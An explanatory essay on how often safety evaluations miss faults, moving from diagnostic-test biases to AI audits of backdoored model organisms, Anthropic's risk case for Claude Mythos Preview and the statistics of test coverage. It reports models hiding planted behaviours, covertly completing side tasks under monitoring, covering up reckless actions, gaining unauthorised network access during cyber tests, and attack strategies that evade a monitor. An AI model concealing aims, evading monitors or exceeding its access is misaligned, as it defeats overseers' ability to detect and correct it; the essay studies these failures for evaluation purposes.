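In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why so many diagnostic tests looked excellent in early studies and later disappointed doctors. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that bowel cancers often release. An early study found raised levels in 35 of 36 patients with bowel cancer. Later studies found raised levels in a much smaller share of people with less advanced cancers. They also found raised levels in people with other diseases.

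Ransohoff and Feinstein concluded that a trial needs a broad spectrum of patients, including mild and severe cases and people whose other illnesses could be mistaken for the disease. Researchers now use the term "spectrum bias" for the error that comes from a narrow range of patients.

Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues measured the size of this error in 1999, using 184 studies of diagnostic tests. They compared the studies by diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group gave ratios three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 4.5. For a test that correctly classifies 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy, the ratio is

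(0.8/0.2) / (0.2/0.8) = 16

Tripling it to 48 with the results for healthy people unchanged would raise the apparent sensitivity to 92% and lower the apparent miss rate from 20% to 8%, without any improvement in the test.

A separate error arises when doctors verify mainly the positive results. Surgery or a biopsy is hard to justify for someone who tested negative, so the cases the test missed tend to remain undiagnosed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease and the test detects 60 of them. Doctors check everyone who tested positive but only a tenth of those who tested negative. They will confirm the 60 detected cases and find about 4 of the 40 missed ones, which gives a sensitivity of 60/64, or 94%, instead of 60%. If they checked no negative results, they would calculate a sensitivity of 100%.

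Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this in 1983. Since doctors checked one negative result in ten, each missed case they found counts as ten, and the estimated sensitivity returns to 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. Importance sampling uses the same weighting, and here too a few heavily weighted cases determine the answer. Because doctors found only four missed cases, the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from about 37% to 85%. The correction also requires doctors to choose which negative results to check at random, or at least for reasons they have recorded.

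Lijmer and colleagues found a related problem in studies that checked positive and negative results by different methods, such as surgery for positives and a later check-up for negatives. Those studies gave odds ratios 2.2 times as high as studies that checked everyone the same way.

### Trying audits on models with planted faults

AI evaluators have no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm whether a model has a hidden fault, but they can deliberately train models to have known faults and count how often an evaluation misses them. These models are called model organisms. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

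The auditor was an AI agent that questioned a model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if a separate grader model judged any of the ten to be right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, a miss rate of 64.5%. With the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts for the model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%, a miss rate of 42%.

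These averages hide large differences that depend on how the researchers planted the fault. Some models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the weaker method, but in only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the stronger one. The miss rate therefore rose from 49% to 78% for the same 14 behaviours. Nine of the 12 tools the researchers added made the agent less successful on the harder group.

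The best way to look for a fault also depended on the fault. Using ordinary chat, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it found the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in only 37. Reading Petri's conversations had led the agent to follow up what they suggested instead of exploring for itself. Which method has the lower overall miss rate depends on how many faults of each kind the benchmark contains. AuditBench gives all 14 behaviours equal weight, and nobody knows how common each would be among real faults.

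Repeating an audit helps less than you would expect from the average miss rate. If every run had an independent 64.5% chance of missing the fault, 16 runs would all miss it about once in 1,100 times. In practice, audits find some faults in nearly every run and others in almost none. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent with ordinary chat succeeded in 1 run out of 16. At that rate, there is a 36% chance that another 16 runs would all miss the behaviour. A tool that turned the model's internal activations into descriptions raised the count to 14 out of 16, so changing the method helped far more than repetition would.

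Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, because training a model on a single narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of it. Faults that arise over the whole course of training may be more diffuse. But their auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger auditor would probably find more. Every model in AuditBench has a fault, and the auditor knew it was looking for one, so the benchmark can't measure a false alarm rate. In a real audit, someone would have to check all ten guesses without knowing whether any was right.

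### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, which its own staff were already using heavily for programming and research. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers two ways the model might have harmful aims that the company's tests had missed. A coherently misaligned model always acts as a single agent with consistent bad aims, though it may be careful enough to hide them. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves badly only in certain circumstances and behaves well otherwise.

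Anthropic considers coherent misalignment the more dangerous of the two, but also the easier to detect. Its argument has four steps:

1. Bad aims that influence most of a model's actions have many opportunities to show themselves.
2. Mythos Preview is poor at keeping secrets, especially in the reasoning it writes during long tasks.
3. Anthropic examined the model in automated audits and in real work inside the company. A model can't dismiss real work as a test, so evaluation awareness is less of a worry there.
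4. A coherently misaligned model would therefore probably have given itself away, and Anthropic saw no sign of harmful aims beyond the tasks it had set.

The evidence for the second step comes from tests in which a model must complete a hidden side task under monitoring. On one of these, when it reasoned at length, Mythos Preview completed the task undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. In another test, an investigator agent tried to extract a password over a long conversation, and none of Anthropic's recent models could reliably protect it. Anthropic has "moderate" confidence that Mythos Preview could not have evaded its assessment.

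Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, disputed the evidence for this conclusion in July 2026, which is different from claiming that the model is misaligned. The same distinction came up in 2025, when METR and an internal team at Anthropic reviewed the company's pilot risk report on an earlier model. Anthropic says both endorsed its assessment of the level of risk but had doubts about some of the argument and evidence.

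Anthropic's document contains reasons for caution. The tests of secrecy put the secret in the model's instructions, which may make it harder to keep than an aim acquired in training. If so, the tests make a hidden aim seem easier to uncover than it is. A misaligned model would also have a motive to fail these tests on purpose. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, partly because scores have changed plausibly from one model to the next, but it did not train the model on the tasks to find out how well it could do.

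Carrying out a hidden task is also much harder than waiting. A model that fails 96% of the time at covert work might still behave well for months if it only had to do its assigned job. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could decide never to risk being caught, in which case its good behaviour would be weak evidence. It considers this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview's predecessor, because it would have expected some less careful model to fail visibly first. That argument is weaker for Mythos Preview, because ability increased more between these two models than between earlier releases.

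In Anthropic's favour, the assessment did find real faults. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to get around obstacles and, in rare cases, appeared to cover up what they had done. But the most worrying examples came from real work inside Anthropic, not from its evaluations. This supports the company's decision to rely heavily on internal use, and also suggests that the evaluations alone would have missed a substantial share of the faults.

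### What the trials on model organisms add

Trials on model organisms test the fourth step directly, by giving auditors a model that is known to be misaligned. Anthropic counts four such exercises, although its descriptions cover five sets of models:

| Models with planted faults | Result |
|---|---|
| One Claude Haiku 3.5 model, trained so that its fault would be hard to discover | Found by human investigators |
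| Ten versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, instructed to behave oddly | 7 found by an automated audit |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, trained in realistic conditions | All 4 rated worse than comparable normal models |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that tried to undermine Anthropic but had no training in hiding it | All 3 found by a person working with an auditing agent |
| The most recent model, which put flaws into code under particular conditions | Missed |

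Adding these up gives 4 misses among 19 models, or 21%. The figure means very little, because more than half of the models were simply instructed to behave oddly and happened to be easy to make. Anthropic describes only the first and last models as having a fault made or chosen to be hard to find. Auditors missed one of those two faults, which gives a miss rate of 50% with a 95% interval from about 1% to 99%.

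Even the success with the Haiku model depends on the unit being counted. Anthropic can count it as one success out of one model, but Sheshadri and colleagues note that one of the four investigating teams did not find the model's hidden objective. Haiku 3.5 was also far less capable than Mythos Preview, so it is a doubtful guide to how well a newer model might hide something.

The dispute is partly about whether the missed model lay outside the assessment's scope. The model misbehaved only in conditions that the audit had not reproduced. Anthropic says the miss is consistent with its claims, because it never claimed that an assessment would find behaviour that occurs rarely or never in its audits and internal use. The company considers the triggering conditions plausible in real use, but they did not occur in the way its staff were using models at the time. A model with the same fault would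 therefore have done no harm until staff changed how they worked, for example by adopting a new tool. Anthropic adds that its monitoring of live use detected the bad behaviour, and that its monitoring of training flagged the data used to instil it.

Excluding these faults is reasonable when the question is whether a model will cause harm in its present use, but they belong in the count when the question is whether it has dangerous tendencies. Leaving out every fault that doesn't appear in the audited cases almost guarantees a low miss rate, as in the 5% row of the worked example. The exclusion is more convincing when evaluators announce it before the trial. The excluded faults also matter to Anthropic's conclusion, because Anthropic names changes in internal use as the main remaining source of risk from context-dependent misalignment.

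By Anthropic's definitions, the missed model was probably a case of context-dependent misalignment, since it misbehaved in narrow conditions and its makers had not trained it to conceal this elsewhere. The miss therefore doesn't refute the claim that a coherently misaligned model would have been detected. But a careful model with consistent bad aims would also behave well in most situations, and auditors might be unable to distinguish the two from their actions alone. The coherently misaligned model should differ in that it would unintentionally reveal its aims in its reasoning or conversation. The claim therefore depends on the tests of secrecy. The earlier exercises add little support because none involved a model of similar ability that was trying to hide.

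### A real fault that audits missed

Model organisms are artificial, but real failures came to light a few months later. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test environments should have been cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models involved were an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

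Anthropic concluded that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of being real and simulated and no permitted solution. After the incidents, it built such a test, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic cautions that this rate is probably too high, because the automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Still, a fault that appears in most runs of a suitable test is not hard to recognise. The earlier audits missed it entirely because they did not cover the situation.

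These incidents don't settle the dispute over Mythos Preview either. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to evade oversight, so the models were reckless but not coherently misaligned as Anthropic uses the term. The incidents are better evidence about context-dependent faults, where Anthropic had already said its audits were weaker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

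### When more dangerous systems are harder to detect

A single miss rate also doesn't show how detection changes with the seriousness of a fault. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a simple model of this that places all dangerous abilities on one scale, from less to more dangerous. A system has a true level y, and evaluators report the highest level at which a test succeeds. Tests above the true level always fail, so the report can be too low but never too high.

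The sensitivity of the tests at level u is r(u), the rate at which they detect that level when no higher test has succeeded. To find the chance that the reported level is no higher than a, divide the range from y down to a into thin slices of width du. Each slice has a probability of 1 − r(u)du of producing no detection, given that none has occurred above it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives

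P(reported level ≤ a) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from a to y

A hypothetical company has promised to stop development if a system reaches level 6, and a new system is at level 8. If r is 1 at every level, the probability that the evaluators fail to notice the system has passed the threshold is e⁻², or 14%. If r is 0.2, the probability is e^(−0.4), or 67%.

A system that has only just crossed the threshold is much harder to catch. At level 6.1, the evaluators would miss the crossing 90% of the time even when r is 1. For a 95% chance of detection, the system has to be about 3/r levels past the threshold, which is 3 levels when r is 1 and 15 when r is 0.2. The 3 comes from the same calculation as in the rule of three. For the system at level 8, the reported level would be too low by an average of 1 level when r is 1 and 4 levels when r is 0.2.

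Evaluators can use the model to decide where to add tests. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate, which keep it up to date, and tests of much more severe dangers, which limit how late evaluators notice that a system has crossed a threshold. If sensitivity falls to zero above level 6, perhaps because more capable systems can hide their abilities, evaluators will never notice that a system has crossed that threshold, however far past it the system goes.

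The weak point is r, and Bova and colleagues accept that it is usually difficult to quantify how well evaluators' tests detect each level. r has to be estimated from trials on systems whose level is known by other means, so it has the same problem as any miss rate. If those systems were easier to assess than the next one will be, the estimate of r will be too high and the predicted delay too short. Putting every danger on one scale also removes the differences between kinds of fault that mattered so much in AuditBench.

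### Failures recorded in use

After release, a developer can compare the faults its evaluations found with those that appeared in use. This avoids the artificiality of planted faults, but it covers only the real failures that somebody noticed. For example, OpenAI's simulated deployment would have caught calculator hacking, but that was the only new behaviour available for such a check, and only because someone had spotted it. One success out of one is compatible with a miss rate of over 90%.

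An evaluation's miss rate can look much too low when it is measured only against the faults a monitor records in use. Suppose there are 100 real faults, 20 overt and 80 subtle, and that the evaluation and the monitor each detect 95% of overt faults and 20% of subtle ones. The monitor records 19 overt faults and 16 subtle ones. The evaluation would have found about 21 of these 35, so its apparent miss rate is 39%, but its true miss rate across all 100 faults is 65%. If the monitor recorded only overt faults, the apparent miss rate would be 5%.

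Monitors have miss rates of their own, and these vary as much as those of evaluations. Anthropic tested one of the AI monitors that read records of its models' work inside the company:

| Cases given to the monitor | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Artificial records of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Hidden side tasks that Mythos Preview had completed | 93% |
| A public set of difficult cases | 87% |
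| Moderate-effort attack strategies devised by a member of METR's staff | 7.5 of 10 |
| The best attack strategy that a person devised | About 0% |

The monitor's miss rate could be 0% or nearly 100%, depending on which row of the table is used. Anthropic considers the bottom row a poor guide to Mythos Preview, because the model seemed unaware of the monitoring system's main weaknesses and had no chance to practise against it. Someone who deliberately corrupted a model's training could teach it those weaknesses, but Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely.

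Anthropic also points out that a monitor needn't catch every attempt. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of escaping, three attempts will all escape less than 1% of the time. The company expects a model that attacked at all to do so more than once. Its supporting calculation considers a model that decides separately on each of n opportunities and attacks with probability 1/n, which makes exactly one attack as likely as possible. The probability of exactly one attack is then

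(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ 37% for large n

so there is a 63% chance of either no attacks or at least two. But most of that 63% is the chance of no attacks. Among models that attacked at all, 58% would do so only once. The figure falls to 16% if the model attacks three times on average, and rises to 86% if it attacks 0.3 times on average. The calculation therefore supports Anthropic's expectation only for models that attack fairly often. Repeated attempts may also share a blind spot, in which case missing one makes it more likely that the monitor will miss the next.

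A failure rate measured by a monitor has the same problems. According to Anthropic's automated monitoring, Mythos Preview was dishonest about reckless actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 2 in a million of its outputs. If the monitoring missed 80% of such cases, the limit would be 10 in a million. Anthropic's researchers examine about 50 flagged records a week, but this can't reveal how many cases the monitor failed to flag. For the company's training and audit records, staff also spent tens of hours reading transcripts, many of them chosen at random or by other means that did not depend on a model's scores, and noticed few important misses. This is the right kind of check, but a random sample is unlikely to contain failures as rare as a few in a million.

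When Anthropic later ran several monitors on the records of the cybersecurity incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Some new offline monitors, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic considers that incident the most worrying. A list of failures compiled by those offline monitors would have left it out, so any miss rate calculated from the list would have been too low.

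### Estimating missed faults from two evaluations

Capture-recapture can estimate the number of missed faults without a complete list of real ones. Ecologists use it to count fish by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults code reviewers overlooked.

Two evaluations examine the same system. One finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second evaluation found half of the faults that the first one found. If it also found half of all the faults there are, its 30 faults imply a total of 60:

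total ≈ (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together, the evaluations found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different faults, so they missed about 10 of the estimated 60. The first evaluation missed about 33%, the second 50% and the two combined 17%. These estimates are rough because the overlap is partly due to chance. An approximate 95% interval for the total number of faults is 50 to 70, so the evaluations could have missed anywhere from 0 to about 20.

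False alarms also distort the result. If five of the faults that only the second evaluation reported were false alarms, the estimated total falls to 40 × 25 / 20 = 50. The evaluations would then have found 45 real faults and missed about 5.

The method assumes that the evaluations are independent, meaning that a fault one of them finds is no easier than average for the other to find. Faults that neither evaluation can find violate this assumption. If the system has another 200 of these faults, the counts are still 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate is still 60.

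A milder version of the problem is probably more common. Suppose two evaluations of the 100 faults in the worked example each miss 5% of overt faults and 80% of subtle ones. Each finds 35 faults, about 21 of which both find, and most of those shared faults are overt. This overlap gives an estimated total of about 58. The evaluators would conclude that they had found 49 faults and missed 9, when they had missed 51. Separate estimates for overt and subtle faults would remove this error, but only if the evaluators could sort the faults correctly and had found enough subtle ones to measure the overlap.

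Choosing very different evaluations helps, because they are less likely to share a blind spot. But if two methods specialise in different faults, as ordinary chat and Petri partly did in AuditBench, they will find few of the same ones, which makes the estimated total too high. For someone worried about missed faults, overestimating the total is usually safer than underestimating it.

This method can be applied to Anthropic's search for incidents like the four it disclosed. A first search of about 141,000 records found three incidents but overlooked a set of records, which later yielded the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million records found all four and no others as severe. Three incidents appeared in both searches, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which leaves none to be found. But the numbers are tiny, and the searches were not independent. The wider one looked for signs of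 internet access and then had Claude review the 9.2 million records it flagged. Both searches could have missed an incident that left no such signs, or one that Claude tends to excuse, and the estimate would be the same.

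## What justifies a restricted test distribution

Evaluations often miss a fault because they leave out the kind of case in which it occurs. A test distribution is restricted if it omits some kinds of case found in use, and nearly all test distributions do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company's own evaluations have this limitation. Developers can't test a model in every situation it might encounter, so they test a smaller set and then have to find out how well the results apply to the rest.

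A good result on a restricted distribution supports a claim about how a system performs in use only if evaluators also know how common the omitted cases are and how often the system could fail on them. Developers don't always give this justification. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish tests of dangerous capabilities but usually don't explain why the results indicate safety. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to make sure that results mean much outside the settings tested.

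### A bound with two parts

Divide the cases in use into those the test covers and those it leaves out. Let w_in and w_out be their shares of use, p_in and p_out their failure rates, and u_in and u_out upper bounds on those rates. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum, and replacing each rate with its upper bound can only increase it:

p = w_in × p_in + w_out × p_out ≤ w_in × u_in + w_out × u_out

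If evaluators have no evidence about the omitted cases, u_out is 1, because all of those cases might fail.

Suppose evaluators test the invented assistant on 300,000 ordinary requests and see no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 for ordinary requests. Long tasks are 1% of all requests and nobody has tested them, so the bound on the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

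or about 1 in 100. Almost all of this comes from the long tasks. A test of 300 million ordinary requests would leave it unchanged, but even a few long tasks would reduce it considerably:

| Long tasks tested | Failures | Upper bound for long tasks | Upper bound for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | About 1 in 100 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 2.6 in 1,000 | 3.6 in 100,000 |

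The bottom row is about three times the true rate of 1.1 in 100,000, which is close enough for many decisions.

The figure of 3.6 in 100,000 is only guaranteed to hold with 90% confidence. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the two is too low could be as high as 10%. To get 95% overall, the evaluators can calculate both bounds at 97.5%, which raises the total to 4.1 in 100,000. The top row doesn't need this correction, because a failure rate can't exceed 1.

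Both bounds also rest on the usual assumptions listed in *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability*, that the judge makes no mistakes and that test cases are drawn as often as they occur in use. In the two-part bound, the second assumption must hold within each part. If the evaluators' long tasks were all about spreadsheets, the 2.6 in 1,000 would not cover long tasks about medicine.

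### Reasons for leaving cases out

Most of the usual reasons for leaving cases out amount to a claim that w_out or u_out is small. Cost is the exception.

| Reason | Evidence it needs | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| The cases cannot occur | A mechanism that prevents them, or logs that show how rare they are | w_out is zero or very small |
| A safeguard blocks them | The safeguard's miss rate on these cases | w_out shrinks |
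| Another test covers them | A result for the same system and the same kind of failure | u_out falls |
| They are too costly to test | None would help, because cost has no bearing on the failure rate | None, so the claim has to be narrower |
| They are unrealistic | Their share of real use | w_out shrinks if the share is small |

An operator can sometimes guarantee that a kind of case never occurs, for instance by making the software reject any request above a certain length. Logs give weaker evidence. If a million logged requests include none of some kind, the rule of three limits that kind's share to 3 in a million. Even if all such requests failed, they would add at most 3 in a million to the overall failure rate, as long as people keep using the system the same way.

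People can easily be wrong about what can't happen, as Anthropic was about internet access in its cybersecurity tests. Its first search for incidents missed records that also came from tests with internet access, and staff noticed them only while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

To show that a safeguard blocks the omitted cases, evaluators have to test it on them. Suppose the operator adds a filter meant to stop long tasks, and it stops all 3,000 that the evaluators send. Its miss rate is then at most 1 in 1,000, so the long tasks that get through make up at most 1 in 100,000 of all requests. Even if all of those failed, the overall bound on the failure rate would be about 2 in 100,000. However, users could no longer run long tasks. If some users have a reason to evade the filter, the 3,000 attempts must also include the kinds of tricks they would use.

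A test of the model without its filter can't provide this evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing the complete system as well as the underlying model, partly because the comparison shows how much the safeguards contribute.

When evaluators say that another test covers the omitted cases, some cases may still fall outside both tests. One team might test requests that take a single step while another tests tasks of 50 steps or more. If 0.5% of requests take between 2 and 49 steps, neither result applies to them, and the upper bound on the overall failure rate can't fall below 0.5%. The tests may also define failure differently. A test that counts only harmful answers gives no upper bound on how often the assistant deletes the wrong file.

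Evaluators often have good reason to skip a test that would take too much time or money, but skipping it leaves u_out at 1. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which models how often each kind of case occurs in the conditions an AI system is meant for, suggests using simulated cases because labelled ones take a long time to collect. A faithful simulation can lower u_out. Without one, the evaluators should narrow the claim to "at most 1 failure in 100,000 ordinary requests" and state that they haven't tested long tasks. A customer who never sends long tasks can still use that figure.

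"Unrealistic" can mean that a test case is rare in use, which evaluators can check against logs. They should look for the feature that caused the failure, not for prompts that look similar. A test prompt with three contradictory dates may look contrived, but a forwarded email chain can easily contain contradictory dates too. "Unrealistic" can also mean that the test itself was faulty, for example because a simulated tool returned nonsense. In that case, evaluators should remove every run with the faulty tool, including the successful ones.

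### Single-prompt tests of systems used in conversation

Many safety tests send a chatbot one prompt and judge one reply, although people often talk to chatbots at length. Anthropic criticised this practice in a paper of 13 November 2026, warning that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Business Standard describes an example from the paper in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a recently widowed relative a financially secure partner. The questions may look harmless individually but together can reveal an intention to target vulnerable people.

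A single-prompt result can't be scaled up to estimate the result for a conversation, because the difference varies in size and direction across models. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% over several turns, while all three Amazon Nova models resisted attacks better over several turns.

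Suppose that 40% of a chatbot's conversations consist of one prompt and one reply, and that 1,000 single-prompt tests produce no failures. The upper bound for those conversations is 0.3%. The overall bound is slightly above 60%, because the test contains none of the longer conversations. If the evaluators add 100 longer conversations and none of them fails, the overall bound becomes

0.4 × 0.3% + 0.6 × 3% ≈ 1.9%

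These sample sizes come from *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for researchers who study chatbots' effects on users' wellbeing. It suggests at least 1,000 items for simple single-prompt tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. As the calculation shows, tests of this size can rule out fairly common failures but not rare ones.

Researchers probably leave conversations out because they take more work to test. Each message depends on the previous reply, so someone has to play the user. Anthropic's paper recommends having another AI model do this and failing the whole conversation if any reply is inappropriate. The result applies to conversations with that simulated user, who may be more patient or more direct than real people. Anthropic's guidance is to explain such differences and, where possible, check the simulation against real use. It also recommends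 testing the product that the claim is about, since a model may behave differently in a consumer chatbot than when a developer's software calls it directly.

### Tests in the wrong proportions

A test can include every kind of case but give some of them too little weight. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) works out what can be concluded from a test without failures when its mix of cases differs from the mix in use. The intended application is nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when something goes wrong. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies for the Sizewell B power station in England to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

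Let wᵢ be the share of stratum i in use, pᵢ its failure rate and nᵢ the number of tests it received. The chance that the whole test produces no failures is about e^(−Σnᵢpᵢ). At 95% confidence, the failure rates must therefore satisfy

Σ nᵢpᵢ ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3

The sum on the left is the number of failures that the test should have produced on average. Bishop and Povyakalo look for the failure rates that make the overall rate as high as possible while keeping that number at 3 or below. The worst arrangement puts all three expected failures in the stratum that is most common in use relative to its number of tests, which gives

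overall rate ≤ 3 × (the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ)

A stratum with fewer than three tests can't account for all three expected failures, because its failure rate can't exceed 1. It adds its full share of use to the bound, and the remaining expected failures are assigned to the next-worst stratum. An untested stratum therefore adds its full share, as in the two-part bound.

Suppose the assistant had passed all 300,000 ordinary requests and all 3,000 long tasks. The ratio wᵢ/nᵢ is about 3.3 in a million for both kinds, so the overall bound is 1 in 100,000. Adding separate bounds for the two kinds would give 2 in 100,000, with only 90% confidence. This sum is looser because it allows three expected failures in each stratum, or six in total.

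Bishop and Povyakalo's own example has 3,000 tests without a failure, divided among five kinds of emergency. If the proportions match those in use, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000. The rarest kind received only six tests because the engineers expected it to make up 0.2% of emergencies. If it actually makes up 10.2%, the bound rises to 40 in 1,000. (The short formula gives 51, which errs on the safe side because it uses an approximation that is poor for so few tests.)

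The remedy is to test rare kinds more often than their expected share requires. Suppose the engineers want protection in case any one kind is 10 percentage points more common than they expected:

| Tests | Worst upper bound |
|---|---|
| The original 3,000 | 40 in 1,000 |
| 300 more of the rarest kind | 2.3 in 1,000 |
| 300 more of every kind | 1 in 1,000 |

Smaller doubts about the test distribution take far fewer tests to cover. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests. If there are also 50 very rare kinds of emergency, ensuring at least five tests of each would add at most 250.

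The method requires that no test fails, that the tests are independent and that the evaluators detect every failure. These assumptions are reasonable for a protection system, because it resets after each shutdown and a simulated emergency that doesn't cause a shutdown is clearly a failure. They are less reasonable for a chatbot, because graders miss some failures and the test prompts are often variations on one another. The bound also wouldn't apply to the assistant's actual test, in which three long tasks failed.

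*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes reweighting the results of existing test cases to match use. Reweighting can't replace this bound when no test has failed, because the estimate is then zero whatever the weights are, even if one kind of case was tested only six times.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Setting u_out to 1 ignores what engineers already know about the untested cases. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this knowledge by assuming the least favourable prior that agrees with it. Zhao and colleagues used this method to work out how far a driverless car must drive. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

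Suppose the evaluators left requests in Portuguese out of the assistant's test. They are 90% confident that these fail no more than once in 100,000, because the model handles similar languages well. They want to be 95% confident in a much looser limit of 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the belief exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000. Each successful test favours the lower rate slightly. To reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the number of successful tests n must satisfy

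(0.9/0.1) × e^(n × (0.001 − 0.00001)) = 19, so n ≈ 755

The rule of three would require 3,000 tests, but the conservative method requires none if the prior confidence is 95%. Evaluators who want to skip the test therefore need very good evidence for their prior belief. No number of successful tests can support a limit stricter than 1 in 100,000, because the prior belief allows the rate to be exactly that.

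Zhao and colleagues warn that the least favourable prior depends on the question being asked. After 100 successful tests in Portuguese, the prior used above implies an average failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, while another prior that agrees equally well with the 90% belief implies about 1 in 2,500. An evaluator who chose the first prior for a different question and reused it to estimate the average failure rate would be too optimistic by a factor of four.

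The calculation also treats the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how to drop this assumption by including doubts about independence in the assessor's prior beliefs.

A closely related calculation shows how far evidence from tested cases extends to untested ones. Zhao and colleagues imagine a driverless car that has covered 69 million miles in City A without a death. With a 90% prior belief that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, this is just enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are in City A. The company now wants to make the same claim about City B:

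| Confidence that City B is no more dangerous than City A | Further miles without a death needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt about whether the cities are comparable adds 19 million miles to the test. At 80%, driving in City A alone could never be enough, because confidence for City B wouldn't exceed 78% no matter how far the car drove in City A. After a certain point, more miles in City A would even increase the miles needed in City B, because a very long record without a death suggests that City A is exceptionally safe, which makes it more plausible that City B is worse.

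An evaluator who applies results from ordinary requests to long tasks assumes that long tasks are no more dangerous. Long tasks give a model new ways to fail, so there is little reason to be even 80% confident in that assumption. A similar assumption about ordinary requests in Portuguese is much easier to defend.

### Guarding against convenient exclusions

Evaluators who choose exclusions after seeing the results can often lower the reported failure rate by luck alone. Suppose 10,000 tests produce 10 failures, and the evaluators split the tests in half by each of ten independent features, such as the time of day, that have no effect on failures. There is a 69% chance that at least one of the 20 halves contains no more than two failures. The evaluators could then justify counting only that half and report a rate of 1 in 2,500 or lower, instead of 1 in 1,000.

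Writing down the exclusions before seeing any results prevents evaluators from choosing them to fit those results. Anthropic's November paper makes a similar recommendation, and Ryan lists defining what to measure before testing as one of its three priorities. A rule such as "leave out requests with attachments of more than 50 pages" works well because anyone can apply it without knowing whether the assistant succeeded. A written scope would also help in disputes like the one over the model organism that Anthropic's auditors missed. If evaluators later find a defect in the test, they can publish the rate both with and without the affected cases.

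Even an exclusion chosen in advance may be a poor one, so evaluators should also recalculate the rate for other reference classes that a critic might reasonably prefer. The assistant's results, with no failures in 300,000 ordinary requests and three in 3,000 long tasks, give these upper bounds:

| Reference class | Upper bound per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary requests only | 1 |
| All requests, with 1% long tasks | 3.6 |
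| All requests, with 2% long tasks | 6.1 |
| All requests, with 5% long tasks | 13.9 |
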